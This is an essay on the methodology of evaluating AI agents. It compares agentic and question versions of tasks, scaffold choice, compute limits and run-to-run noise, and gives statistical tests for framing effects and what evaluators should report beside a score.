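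The evaluator also has to say which items the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own items from accuracy on similar items in general. One score can estimate both, but the second estimate is less certain. The shop needs the second estimate because its future refunds won't be the ones in the test.

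### Build versions that change one thing at a time

In the following invented example, two models attempt 200 refund cases, each in four versions.

| Version | What the model has to do | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Read the order and the policy, then state the refund due | 80% | 76% |
| Agentic wording and format | Read the same facts, presented with a goal, and reply with a refund command | 78% | 77% |
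| Information to be found | Look up the order and the policy before giving the command | 60% | 74% |
| Full agent task | Also carry out the refund in several steps, seeing the result of each | 55% | 75% |

From the question to the full agent task, A's score falls by 25 points and B's by 1, so their framing effects differ by 24 points. The intermediate versions show where this difference arises. Changing the wording and format lowers A's score by 2 points and raises B's by 1, which accounts for 3 of the 24 points. Having to find the information lowers A's score by 18 points and B's by 3, which accounts for 15. The remaining steps lower A's score by 5 points and raise B's by 1, which accounts for the other 6.

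If the evaluator ran only the question and the full task, they would know that A does much worse as an agent but not why. Results from the other versions suggest that the problem is searching. If the shop can supply the order and the policy in the prompt, A is about as good as B.

All four versions need the same criterion for success, such as refunding the right order by the right amount. They also need the same scorer, as far as possible, because changing the scorer can change the results. In Gringras's study of scaffolds and safety, replacing the language-model judge with a keyword rule for detecting refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings.

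Matched items also need checking by hand. Hsu and Lu wrote a complete solution to each of their 18 customer-service tasks and replayed it to confirm that it left the database in the right state. But a replay can't detect every mistake. An audit after the first batch of runs found that eight of the tasks misrepresented what the customer in the original task knew or wanted, so Hsu and Lu repaired them and repeated 384 trials.

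The evaluator should choose items by testing them on other models, or on the same model in a separate run whose results don't count toward its score. Keeping only the items that the model passes as questions, in order to attribute any later failure to acting, exaggerates the loss. If a model has a 50% chance on each of 100 items, it will pass about 50 of them the first time. Its question score on those 50 is 100%, but it would pass only about half of them if it attempted the same questions again.

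### The order of the steps can change the split

The 15 points attributed to searching depend on the sequence in which the evaluator added the components. Imagine a fifth version that keeps the question's wording and answer format but makes the model look up the order and the policy. Suppose A scores 70% on it. Adding searching first then lowers A's score by 10 points, and adding the agentic wording and format lowers it by another 10. In the original sequence, wording and format lowered it by 2 points and searching by 18.

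Both orders lead from 80% to 60%, and neither is more correct. The drop attributed to each component depends on the order because the components interact. Perhaps A stops searching too soon when the prompt describes a goal, so the wording barely lowers the score unless the task requires searching. An evaluator can report both orders or their average, which is 14 points for searching and 6 for wording and format. Testing every combination of three components would take eight versions, and some combinations make no sense, such as carrying out several actions without a format for actions. Reversing the order of the two components that seem most likely to interact is usually enough.

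### Match the computation or vary it

Agents often use far more computation than models that answer directly, so the evaluator should limit computation per item rather than per step. To test whether extra reasoning explains a gain from acting, the evaluator can also give the question version as many tokens as the agent used, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts.

A single limit may still suit one model better than another. Measuring success at several limits solves this, and it needn't require new runs. In the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), run by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission tested agents together. The cybersecurity experiment ran two open models, E and F, with limits of 2.5 million and in some cases 5 million tokens. To estimate success at a lower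 limit, the testers counted only the successful runs that had used fewer tokens than that. For both models, success had almost stopped rising before 1 million tokens. This method assumes that an agent with a lower limit would have worked in the same way, which may be false if the agent knows how many tokens it has left.

The curves also helped explain failures. On Cybench, the harder of the two benchmarks, Model E hit the 2.5-million-token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. Few of these failures happened because the limit was too low. Doubling it produced almost no additional successes, since Model E was mostly repeating itself.

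### Run every version with every model, more than once

Every model should attempt every item in every version. If only the strongest models attempt the agentic version, or if the items differ between versions, the comparison mixes the effect of framing with the effects of model and item choice. Hsu and Lu also ran the versions of each task close together in time and rotated their order, so that a change in the provider's service was unlikely to affect one version more than another.

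An agent can get different results on the same task from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two scaffolds and two temperature settings for each model, and ran each setup ten times. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't prevent this variation. In one case, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens, then one searched a single file and failed to fix the bug, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed it.

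Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the test measures. In one scaffold, it lowered the score of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise and recommends averaging several runs instead.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures assume an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing two framing effects involves four scores instead of two, so detecting a 2-point difference between the effects would take about 18 runs of each model in each version. Detecting an effect as large as the 24 points in the example takes far fewer runs.

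These calculations cover only the variation between runs on the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes this from the noise that comes from the choice of tasks. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, and neither model's answers change between runs. A different set of 100 questions could still easily put the first model ahead.

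Repeated runs are still worthwhile. In Wang's data, when two models answered the same questions, the noise from varying answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing models question by question and averaging several runs reduced the smallest significant difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. The gain may be smaller when comparing framings, because changing the framing can alter which items are hard. In Miller's example with evenly spread item difficulties, a second run reduces the variance by a third and four runs halve it, but no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds. In the joint testing exercise, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

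### Count failures by kind

An attempt can fail because the model answers incorrectly, refuses, issues a malformed command, gives up or reaches a limit, or because the test environment breaks. These failures have different implications for capability, and they can affect the agentic and non-agentic versions unequally, since only the agentic version has an environment that can break.

The joint testing exercise found such faults by searching the records of Intercode, a set of 79 hacking tasks, for phrases such as "service unavailable". They appeared in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One task's instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. In another part of the exercise, a simulated GitHub search tool didn't accept the real site's syntax, so an agent that knew how to search GitHub was at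 a disadvantage.

The figures of 13% and 40% don't show how many failures the environment caused. A more capable agent might have worked around the fault, and an agent that tries a lot of bad ideas will see more error messages. Leaving out every affected attempt could therefore inflate the weaker model's score. Repairing the fault and rerunning the task is better. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can report two scores, one that counts the affected attempts as failures and one that excludes them.

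The two models also failed in different ways. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts under the standard prompt, while Model E did so in less than 10%. In 33% of all its attempts, Model F called a nonexistent tool at least once, compared with 2% for Model E. A better prompt might reduce either problem without improving the model's knowledge of security, so a single failure rate would leave out useful information.

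Labelling technical failures separately helps only if the scoring formula uses the label. The exercise's safety tests adapted some chat questions by changing requests like "how can I do this" to "do this for me" and adding tools. Annotators marked a task "NA" when a technical failure prevented them from judging whether the agent had behaved safely. But the pass rate was the number of passes divided by all tasks, including those marked "NA", so a technical failure lowered the score as much as unsafe behaviour did.

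Even a careful exercise's summary needs checking against its results. In the detailed analysis, higher temperatures lowered Model E's success rate and had little effect on Model F's, but the list of key findings swaps the two models.

### The error of a paired difference

Suppose that model A passed 60 of the 200 refund cases only as questions and 10 only as full agent tasks. If *b* and *c* are these two counts and *n* is the number of items, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is

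√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This is Miller's formula for paired differences, applied to pass/fail results. Here it gives a standard error of √(70 − 12.5)/200, or 3.8 points. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 standard errors, so A's loss of 25 points has an interval of about 18 to 32 points. Treating the two versions as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 4.5 points.

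The pass rates alone aren't enough to calculate this error. A's scores of 80% and 55% are also consistent with *b* = 50 and *c* = 0, which gives 3.1 points, or with *b* = 90 and *c* = 40, which gives 5.4. Evaluators should therefore publish *b* and *c*, or preferably the result for every item. If a paper reports only the two rates and a p-value from McNemar's test, the reader can still recover the counts with a method from Hirji and Fagerland's (2011) *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*. They also point out that the test and the interval use slightly different standard errors. The test assumes no effect, so its standard error leaves out the (b − c)²/n term.

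The formula assumes that the items are independent, but the belief tasks weren't, because each goal appeared in five contexts. Miller found that accounting for groups of related items tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions share a passage. The interval also relies on an approximation that works best with many items. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) warns against using that approximation for tests about the size of this one or smaller.

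### Testing whether the models differ

A's loss is significant. Suppose that B passed 17 items only as questions and 15 only as full agent tasks, so that its loss of 1 point has a standard error of 2.8 and could easily be chance. To conclude that framing affects A more than B, the evaluator has to test the difference between the losses directly, because two similar losses can fall just on either side of the threshold for significance.

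A simple way to calculate an interval for the framing-by-model interaction is the *bootstrap*. The evaluator draws 200 items at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' results on all versions of an item together. The evaluator then calculates each model's framing effect on this new set, subtracts one from the other, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If the items come in groups, the evaluator should draw whole groups, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does.

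If A's and B's changes are uncorrelated across items, the bootstrap interval will be close to the one from combining their standard errors. The combined standard error is √(3.8² + 2.8²), or 4.7 points, which gives an interval of about 15 to 33 points around the 24-point difference. The bootstrap also gives the right interval when both models do poorly on the same items.

The components are harder to establish than the total. Even if changing the wording and format altered only 10 results for each model, the 3-point difference between the models would have a standard error of 2.2 points, so its confidence interval would include zero. The evaluator could conclude that framing affects the models differently, but not that wording and format do.

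Hsu and Lu used a permutation test, which suits small samples. For each task, they considered swapping the two condition labels for both models at once. If the conditions made no difference to the gap between the models, these swaps would often produce a change in the gap at least as large as the real one. The p-value is the share of possible swaps that produce such a change.

### Points and odds can disagree

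Suppose one model's pass rate falls from 90% to 80% when it has to act, and another's falls from 50% to 31%. The first loses 10 percentage points and the second loses 19. But the first model's odds of passing fall from 9 to 4 and the second's from 1 to about 0.45, so both are divided by about 2.25. An evaluator would therefore find an interaction between model and framing when measuring in percentage points but not when measuring in odds.

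Whether to compare the losses in percentage points or in odds depends on the purpose. Points suit a shop with 1,000 refunds to process, because the losses mean 100 additional failures with the first model and 190 with the second. Odds are better for finding out whether acting makes the task harder for one model in particular, because the same increase in difficulty lowers a success rate by more points near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

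The invented refund models differ on both scales. A's odds fall to 31% of their original value and B's to 95%. A also scores higher than B on questions but lower on the full task. When the order reverses like this, no change of scale that keeps higher scores higher can remove the interaction. The same is true when two models tie under one framing but differ under the other. When the models stay in the same order, the evaluator should report both scales.

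Neither scale helps much when scores are near the bottom or top of the range. The Haiku models had little room to fall on the false-belief items, and a pass rate of zero makes the odds ratio useless. A pilot with other models can help the evaluator find items of medium difficulty. Hsu and Lu made a useful check after their experiment by removing the tasks that all four models had always passed or always failed. This left 11 or 12 of the 18 tasks in the easier conditions and 16 in the hardest, and the same number of model pairs differed significantly in each condition as before.

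### Many tests and no difference

Five models make ten pairs, and comparing each pair on the three steps between four versions takes 30 tests. Even if framing affected all the models equally, about one or two of these tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The evaluator should name the main comparison before seeing any results and correct the others for multiple testing. Holm's method, which Hsu and Lu used, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is not significant.

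The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as proof that two versions are equivalent. Model B lost only 1 point, but its 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 4.5. To show equivalence, the evaluator has to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then show that the interval lies entirely within that margin. The usual test uses a 90% interval, which for B runs from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 3.7. This extends beyond even a generous margin of 5 points, so B's result doesn't establish equivalence.

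Narrow margins require large tests. With a margin of 2 points and B's rate of changed results (16% of items), an evaluator would need more than 1,000 items even if the two pass rates were identical. Gringras's main experiment was large enough to show that the ReAct scaffold's effect, although statistically significant, was within the 2-point margin. The experiment on question format found no significant difference for facts about AI, but it was much smaller, so Gringras rightly doesn't call the two formats equivalent there.

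### Two ideas from psychometrics

Psychologists faced similar problems when they gave one test to different groups of people. They call a test *measurement invariant* if people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to. In symbols, for a score *Y*, an ability *θ* and a group *G*,

P(Y | θ, G) = P(Y | θ)

For language models, the groups might be model families. If two models are equally good at handling refunds but one scores lower because its developer trained it on a different command format, the agentic version isn't invariant.

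Invariance can fail badly when a test moves from people to models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a personality questionnaire on which language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that evaluators can't assume invariance between models on benchmarks like MMLU either, because developers train models on different material to different degrees.

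Psychologists check test items for *differential item functioning*, which means that people from different groups score differently on an item despite having equal ability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) applies a standard check of this kind to families of language models. Such a check requires deciding which models have equal ability, which is difficult. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) avoids the usual check for this reason, since the language of a test affects a model's overall score as well as its score on each item. Framing causes the same problem. Suppose model A does better on questions than on agentic tasks, relative to model B. Matching the models by their question scores will make the agentic items look biased against A, while matching them by their agentic scores will make the question items look biased in A's favour. The data can't show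 which comparison is fair, so the evaluator has to decide from the definition of the capability.

The other idea is the *multitrait-multimethod* design, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. It measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods. An evaluator could test many models on refunds and on scheduling, with a question version and an agentic version of each. The two refund scores should pass three checks:

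- They should be positively correlated across models.
- Their correlation should be higher than the correlation between refund questions and agentic scheduling, which share neither the subject nor the format.
- It should also be higher than the correlation between agentic refunds and agentic scheduling, which share only the format.

Suppose agentic and non-agentic refund scores correlate at 0.5 across models, while agentic refund and agentic scheduling scores correlate at 0.8. The agentic refund score would depend more on being good at agent tasks than on being good at refunds. Leaderboards rarely allow this comparison, and the design needs many models. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.5 runs from about 0.07 to 0.77.

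So far, researchers have used this design mainly to study the personalities language models display, as in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) shows why the first check isn't enough. It measured six traits of simulated users by several methods, and the correlation between methods averaged 0.73. Of 360 comparisons, 99% passed the first check, but only 68% passed all three.

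*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes the design for language models in general, with methods such as direct, paraphrased and translated prompts. In one hypothetical example, a model understands an idiom when prompted in English but not in Bengali, and the paper concludes that the apparent capability was an artefact of English. That conclusion is too strong, because the model may understand the idiom but have poor Bengali, just as model A may be good at refunds but bad at searching.

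## What a capability claim should report

A test score doesn't by itself establish the most a model can do, how it compares with another model under equal conditions, or what a deployed system will do. Each of these claims needs different additional evidence. For example, Model A's 55% in the refund example doesn't show that A can't do any better, that it is worse than a rival that scored 65% in someone else's test, or that it will get 45% of a shop's real refunds wrong.

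### The most a model can do

Safety evaluators usually want to know the most a model can do, because people who want to misuse it may work hard to get results. A score is usually only a lower bound on that maximum, so successes are more informative than failures.

A question-only test can understate or overstate a model's capability. Among the four stronger models in the belief tasks, a safety team that saw only the question scores would have worried least about GPT-5 and most about Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5 was by far the best of the four at creating false beliefs, which is part of deceiving people, and Gemini scored lowest. It is less certain that the question test overstated Gemini's capability, because a better scaffold or more reasoning might have raised its agentic score.

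Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved almost none of the pencil puzzles until it could check its moves, so the question version of a task can miss a capability almost completely. People who break into computers also find out quickly whether an attempt worked, so a score near zero on written questions about hacking would be weak evidence that a model can't hack.

A spending limit can hide a capability too. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR in which models rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Its developers say other software benchmarks often limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. A $10 limit would have stopped that run at 4% of its final cost. More money doesn't always help, though.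 A single run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600, and no model rebuilt any of the programs in that group.

### How two models compare

When comparing models, equal test conditions matter more than the highest possible scores. METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, according to Starace, and spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested but less on the rest. This is a sensible use of limited staff time if the aim is to find out what the most important models can do, but it is a problem for anyone who uses the results to rank the models.

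Suppose two models could each reach 70% with a good scaffold. Evaluators tune the scaffold for one model for weeks and get 68%, but run the other with default settings and get 55%. Both scores are correct lower bounds on what the models can do, but the 13-point difference comes entirely from the tuning.

Framing can also make comparisons between models misleading. If one company publishes a question score for its model and another publishes an agentic score, the gap reflects both the difference between the models and the effect of having to act. Even when both companies use the question version, the result may not apply to agents. Model A beat Model B by 4 points on refund questions but lost by 20 points on the full task.

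### What a deployed system will do

A forecast about a deployed system needs evidence from that system, or from a test that closely resembles its work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports rapid gains in METR's tests of public models, while *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how well agents do in the company's own research. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours.

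In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from such data that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score, while real work is messier. METR's own results support part of this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

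Naam is right that a time horizon poorly predicts how much work an agent will finish inside a company, but that doesn't mean METR measured the wrong thing. A model may be able to complete a long task with clear instructions and a checkable answer, yet fail at a much shorter one that depends on things nobody wrote down.

OpenAI's average also combines kinds of work with very different success rates. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. The figures go out of date quickly, too. Success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from its March level of 23%.

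A buyer also needs to know what each success costs. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 coding tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. But tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A buyer who saw only the pass rates might treat the scaffolds as interchangeable and pay far more than necessary.

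### One scaffold for every model, or the best one for each

Evaluators disagree about which scaffold to use, partly because they have different claims in mind. The fullest case for a single standard is a position paper by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*. They argue that when two models are tested in different scaffolds, nobody can tell how much of the gap in their scores comes from the models. They propose standardizing everything around the model, including how the scaffold stores past events, how it passes on tool calls, and the state of the websites and databases. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools.

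They compare a standard scaffold to a wind tunnel, where engineers testing two wing shapes hold the air speed and temperature fixed so that only the wing changes. The scaffold would have numbered versions, and evaluators would not compare scores across versions.

METR comes closer to giving a model the best scaffold evaluators can build for it, at least for the models it tunes. The main argument for this is that a standard scaffold may suit some models better than others. Zhu and colleagues recommend smolagents, an open-source scaffold whose prompt has about 2,000 words and includes worked examples and a planning procedure. The scaffold prompt in a well-known function-calling benchmark has about 200 words. Long instructions tend to help models that wouldn't otherwise plan or check their work, so the longer prompt would probably narrow the gap between weak and strong models.

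Their argument against using production agents such as Claude Code as a standard also raises a problem for neutral scaffolds. They argue that a company designs its agent around its own model and often trains the model to work with it. If so, that model's score may fall more than its rivals' scores when evaluators move it to a neutral scaffold. The drop would reflect a real property of the model, but it wouldn't show how well the model can work as an agent.

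The best scaffold for one model may not be the best for another. With the same tools on the harder GAIA questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better with a rater to check its answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better without one. Fixing the scaffold makes a comparison repeatable, but it doesn't show that the result holds in other scaffolds. Running all the models in two or three shared scaffolds would test that. If the same model wins in each, the choice of scaffold hardly matters for that comparison. If not, the evaluator should report that the ranking depends on the scaffold instead of naming a winner.

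Evaluators who prefer tuned scaffolds could make the comparison fairer by putting the same effort into tuning for every model, for example two days of an engineer's time and a fixed budget for practice runs on separate tasks. This would remove the most obvious source of bias, though it wouldn't find each model's true maximum.

A buyer may reasonably ignore both approaches and test only the product they intend to use. Golev recommends choosing a model and scaffold as a pair, by their pass rate within a budget for tokens and time. Zhu and colleagues accept that products need such tests, and object only to using the results to compare the underlying models. Testing the product is best for deciding what to buy, but poor for assessing safety. A criminal who gets hold of a model won't necessarily use the scaffold its developer intended, so good behaviour or low scores in the official product don't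 show the limits of what the model could do elsewhere.

### Whether acting is part of the capability

Someone might object that controlling for the effect of framing removes what a buyer cares about. Agents have to plan, search and recover from mistakes, so a model that can't do these things lacks the capability. Zhu and colleagues make a similar argument when they reject question benchmarks as a substitute for agent tests. In their view, agentic capability appears only over a series of decisions and their consequences.

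The objection is right about how to score an agent. If the shop wants a model that handles refunds alone, Model A's score is 55%, and it would be a serious mistake to raise it to 80% because A can answer the questions. But the shop can also run a question version, leave the agentic score unchanged, and use the second score to help explain the first.

Some of what makes an agentic test hard isn't part of any capability that people want to measure. Models without built-in tool calling have to write each call as text for the scaffold to interpret. If a model adds a stray comma, a strict scaffold will reject the call while a lenient one will correct it, so the same output can fail one test and pass another. A buyer whose own software is strict should care about that comma, but it is very weak evidence of whether the model can plan.

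### What published papers leave out

Readers can judge what a score means only if papers describe their tests fully, and most papers don't. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields including medicine, law, coding, education and science. It used a language model to extract the details from the full text of 4,766 papers and the abstracts of the rest.

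Each paper's strongest model was a median of 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index (the study's abstract gives 10.85). For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Fewer than one in five of the full papers give a date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assume that the others ran their tests 180 days before publication. If they assume a year instead, the median gap falls to 3.83 points. The median is 3.52 points among the 746 papers that give a usable date. This may be because the usual delay is nearer to a year, in which case the headline figure is much too high. However, papers that give dates may also differ in other ways. About 28% of the medical papers gave one, compared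 with 5% of the coding papers.

The findings on disclosure don't depend on this assumption, and they are more relevant to framing. Of the full papers that tested a model able to use tools, only 5.6% said whether it had access to them. Readers of the others can't be sure whether the model answered from the prompt or could look things up. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% said whether it was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model.

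About half of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a typical example, which they composed from many papers. In it, researchers test GPT-4o mini on written medical cases, with no tools or reasoning, and report that language models fail at diagnosis. A doctor who reads the abstract reasonably concludes that AI can't diagnose patients.

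The audit found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions used more outdated models than papers with positive ones. The negative papers' models were on average 0.29 points less outdated, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The audit also can't show that any paper's conclusion is wrong, since nobody repeated the tests with a better model or setup.

The paper also tries to show how much a weak setup can lower a score. It starts with a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and ends at 9.9% after nine downgrades, such as removing tools or using a simpler scaffold. This drop doesn't measure elicitation, because the three downgrades with measured scores also switch to an older model, and the other six scores are estimates based on the closest public results.

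### What current guidance asks for

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, and suggest that journals reject without review any paper that omits the exact model version, the kind of capability it claims to measure, or whether reasoning was on. Tools and scaffolding are among the other items, so a paper could pass this initial check without reporting whether its model could act. Even a paper that reports its whole configuration may have tested only one version of the task.

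Official guidance is less specific about agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary and draws NIST's attention to agent reliability. A best-practice document from the network behind the joint testing exercise (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes agentic evaluations from its scope. It says many of its practices still apply to them, but refers readers to NIST's draft and an example protocol by METR for problems such as scaffold design.

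The NIST draft is voluntary and the network's document doesn't cover agents, so neither requires evaluators to run matched agentic and non-agentic versions of a task.

METR's work is the strongest argument for asking about elicitation. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, METR found in 2024 that the gap between a carefully elicited agent and a naive setup was much larger than the gap between successive versions of a model. An evaluator who names the model but not the setup may therefore omit the more important fact.

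OpenAI thinks AI companies should be required to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up their own research. Such a rule would produce more figures like OpenAI's 46%. These figures would help people judge deployed systems, but they wouldn't show why an agent failed, because there is no version of the same work posed as questions to compare them with.

### What to publish beside a score

Most of the following takes little work to report because the evaluator already has the information. Only the question version and the additional scaffold require new runs.

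| What to publish | The mistake it would expose |
|---|---|
| The claim that the score is meant to support | A reader takes one agent's result as the limit of what the model can do |
| The exact model version and the date of the test | A paper about "AI" tested a model that was already years old |
| The reasoning setting and the limits on tokens, time and money for each item | One model could reason for longer than the other, or a run ended before it could succeed |
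| The full scaffold, including prompts and tools, and the time spent tuning it for each model | A model leads only because the evaluators worked harder on it |
| The score on a question version of the same items | A model that understands the task but can't find the facts looks as if it lacks the knowledge |
| The score in at least one other scaffold | A ranking holds in only one scaffold |
| The result for every item, version and run | A difference between the versions, or between the models' losses, is due to chance |
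| The number of failures of each kind, including refusals and technical faults | A broken search tool counts as a lack of ability |
| For a deployed system, success and cost for each kind of work | A good average hides a task that the system usually gets wrong |
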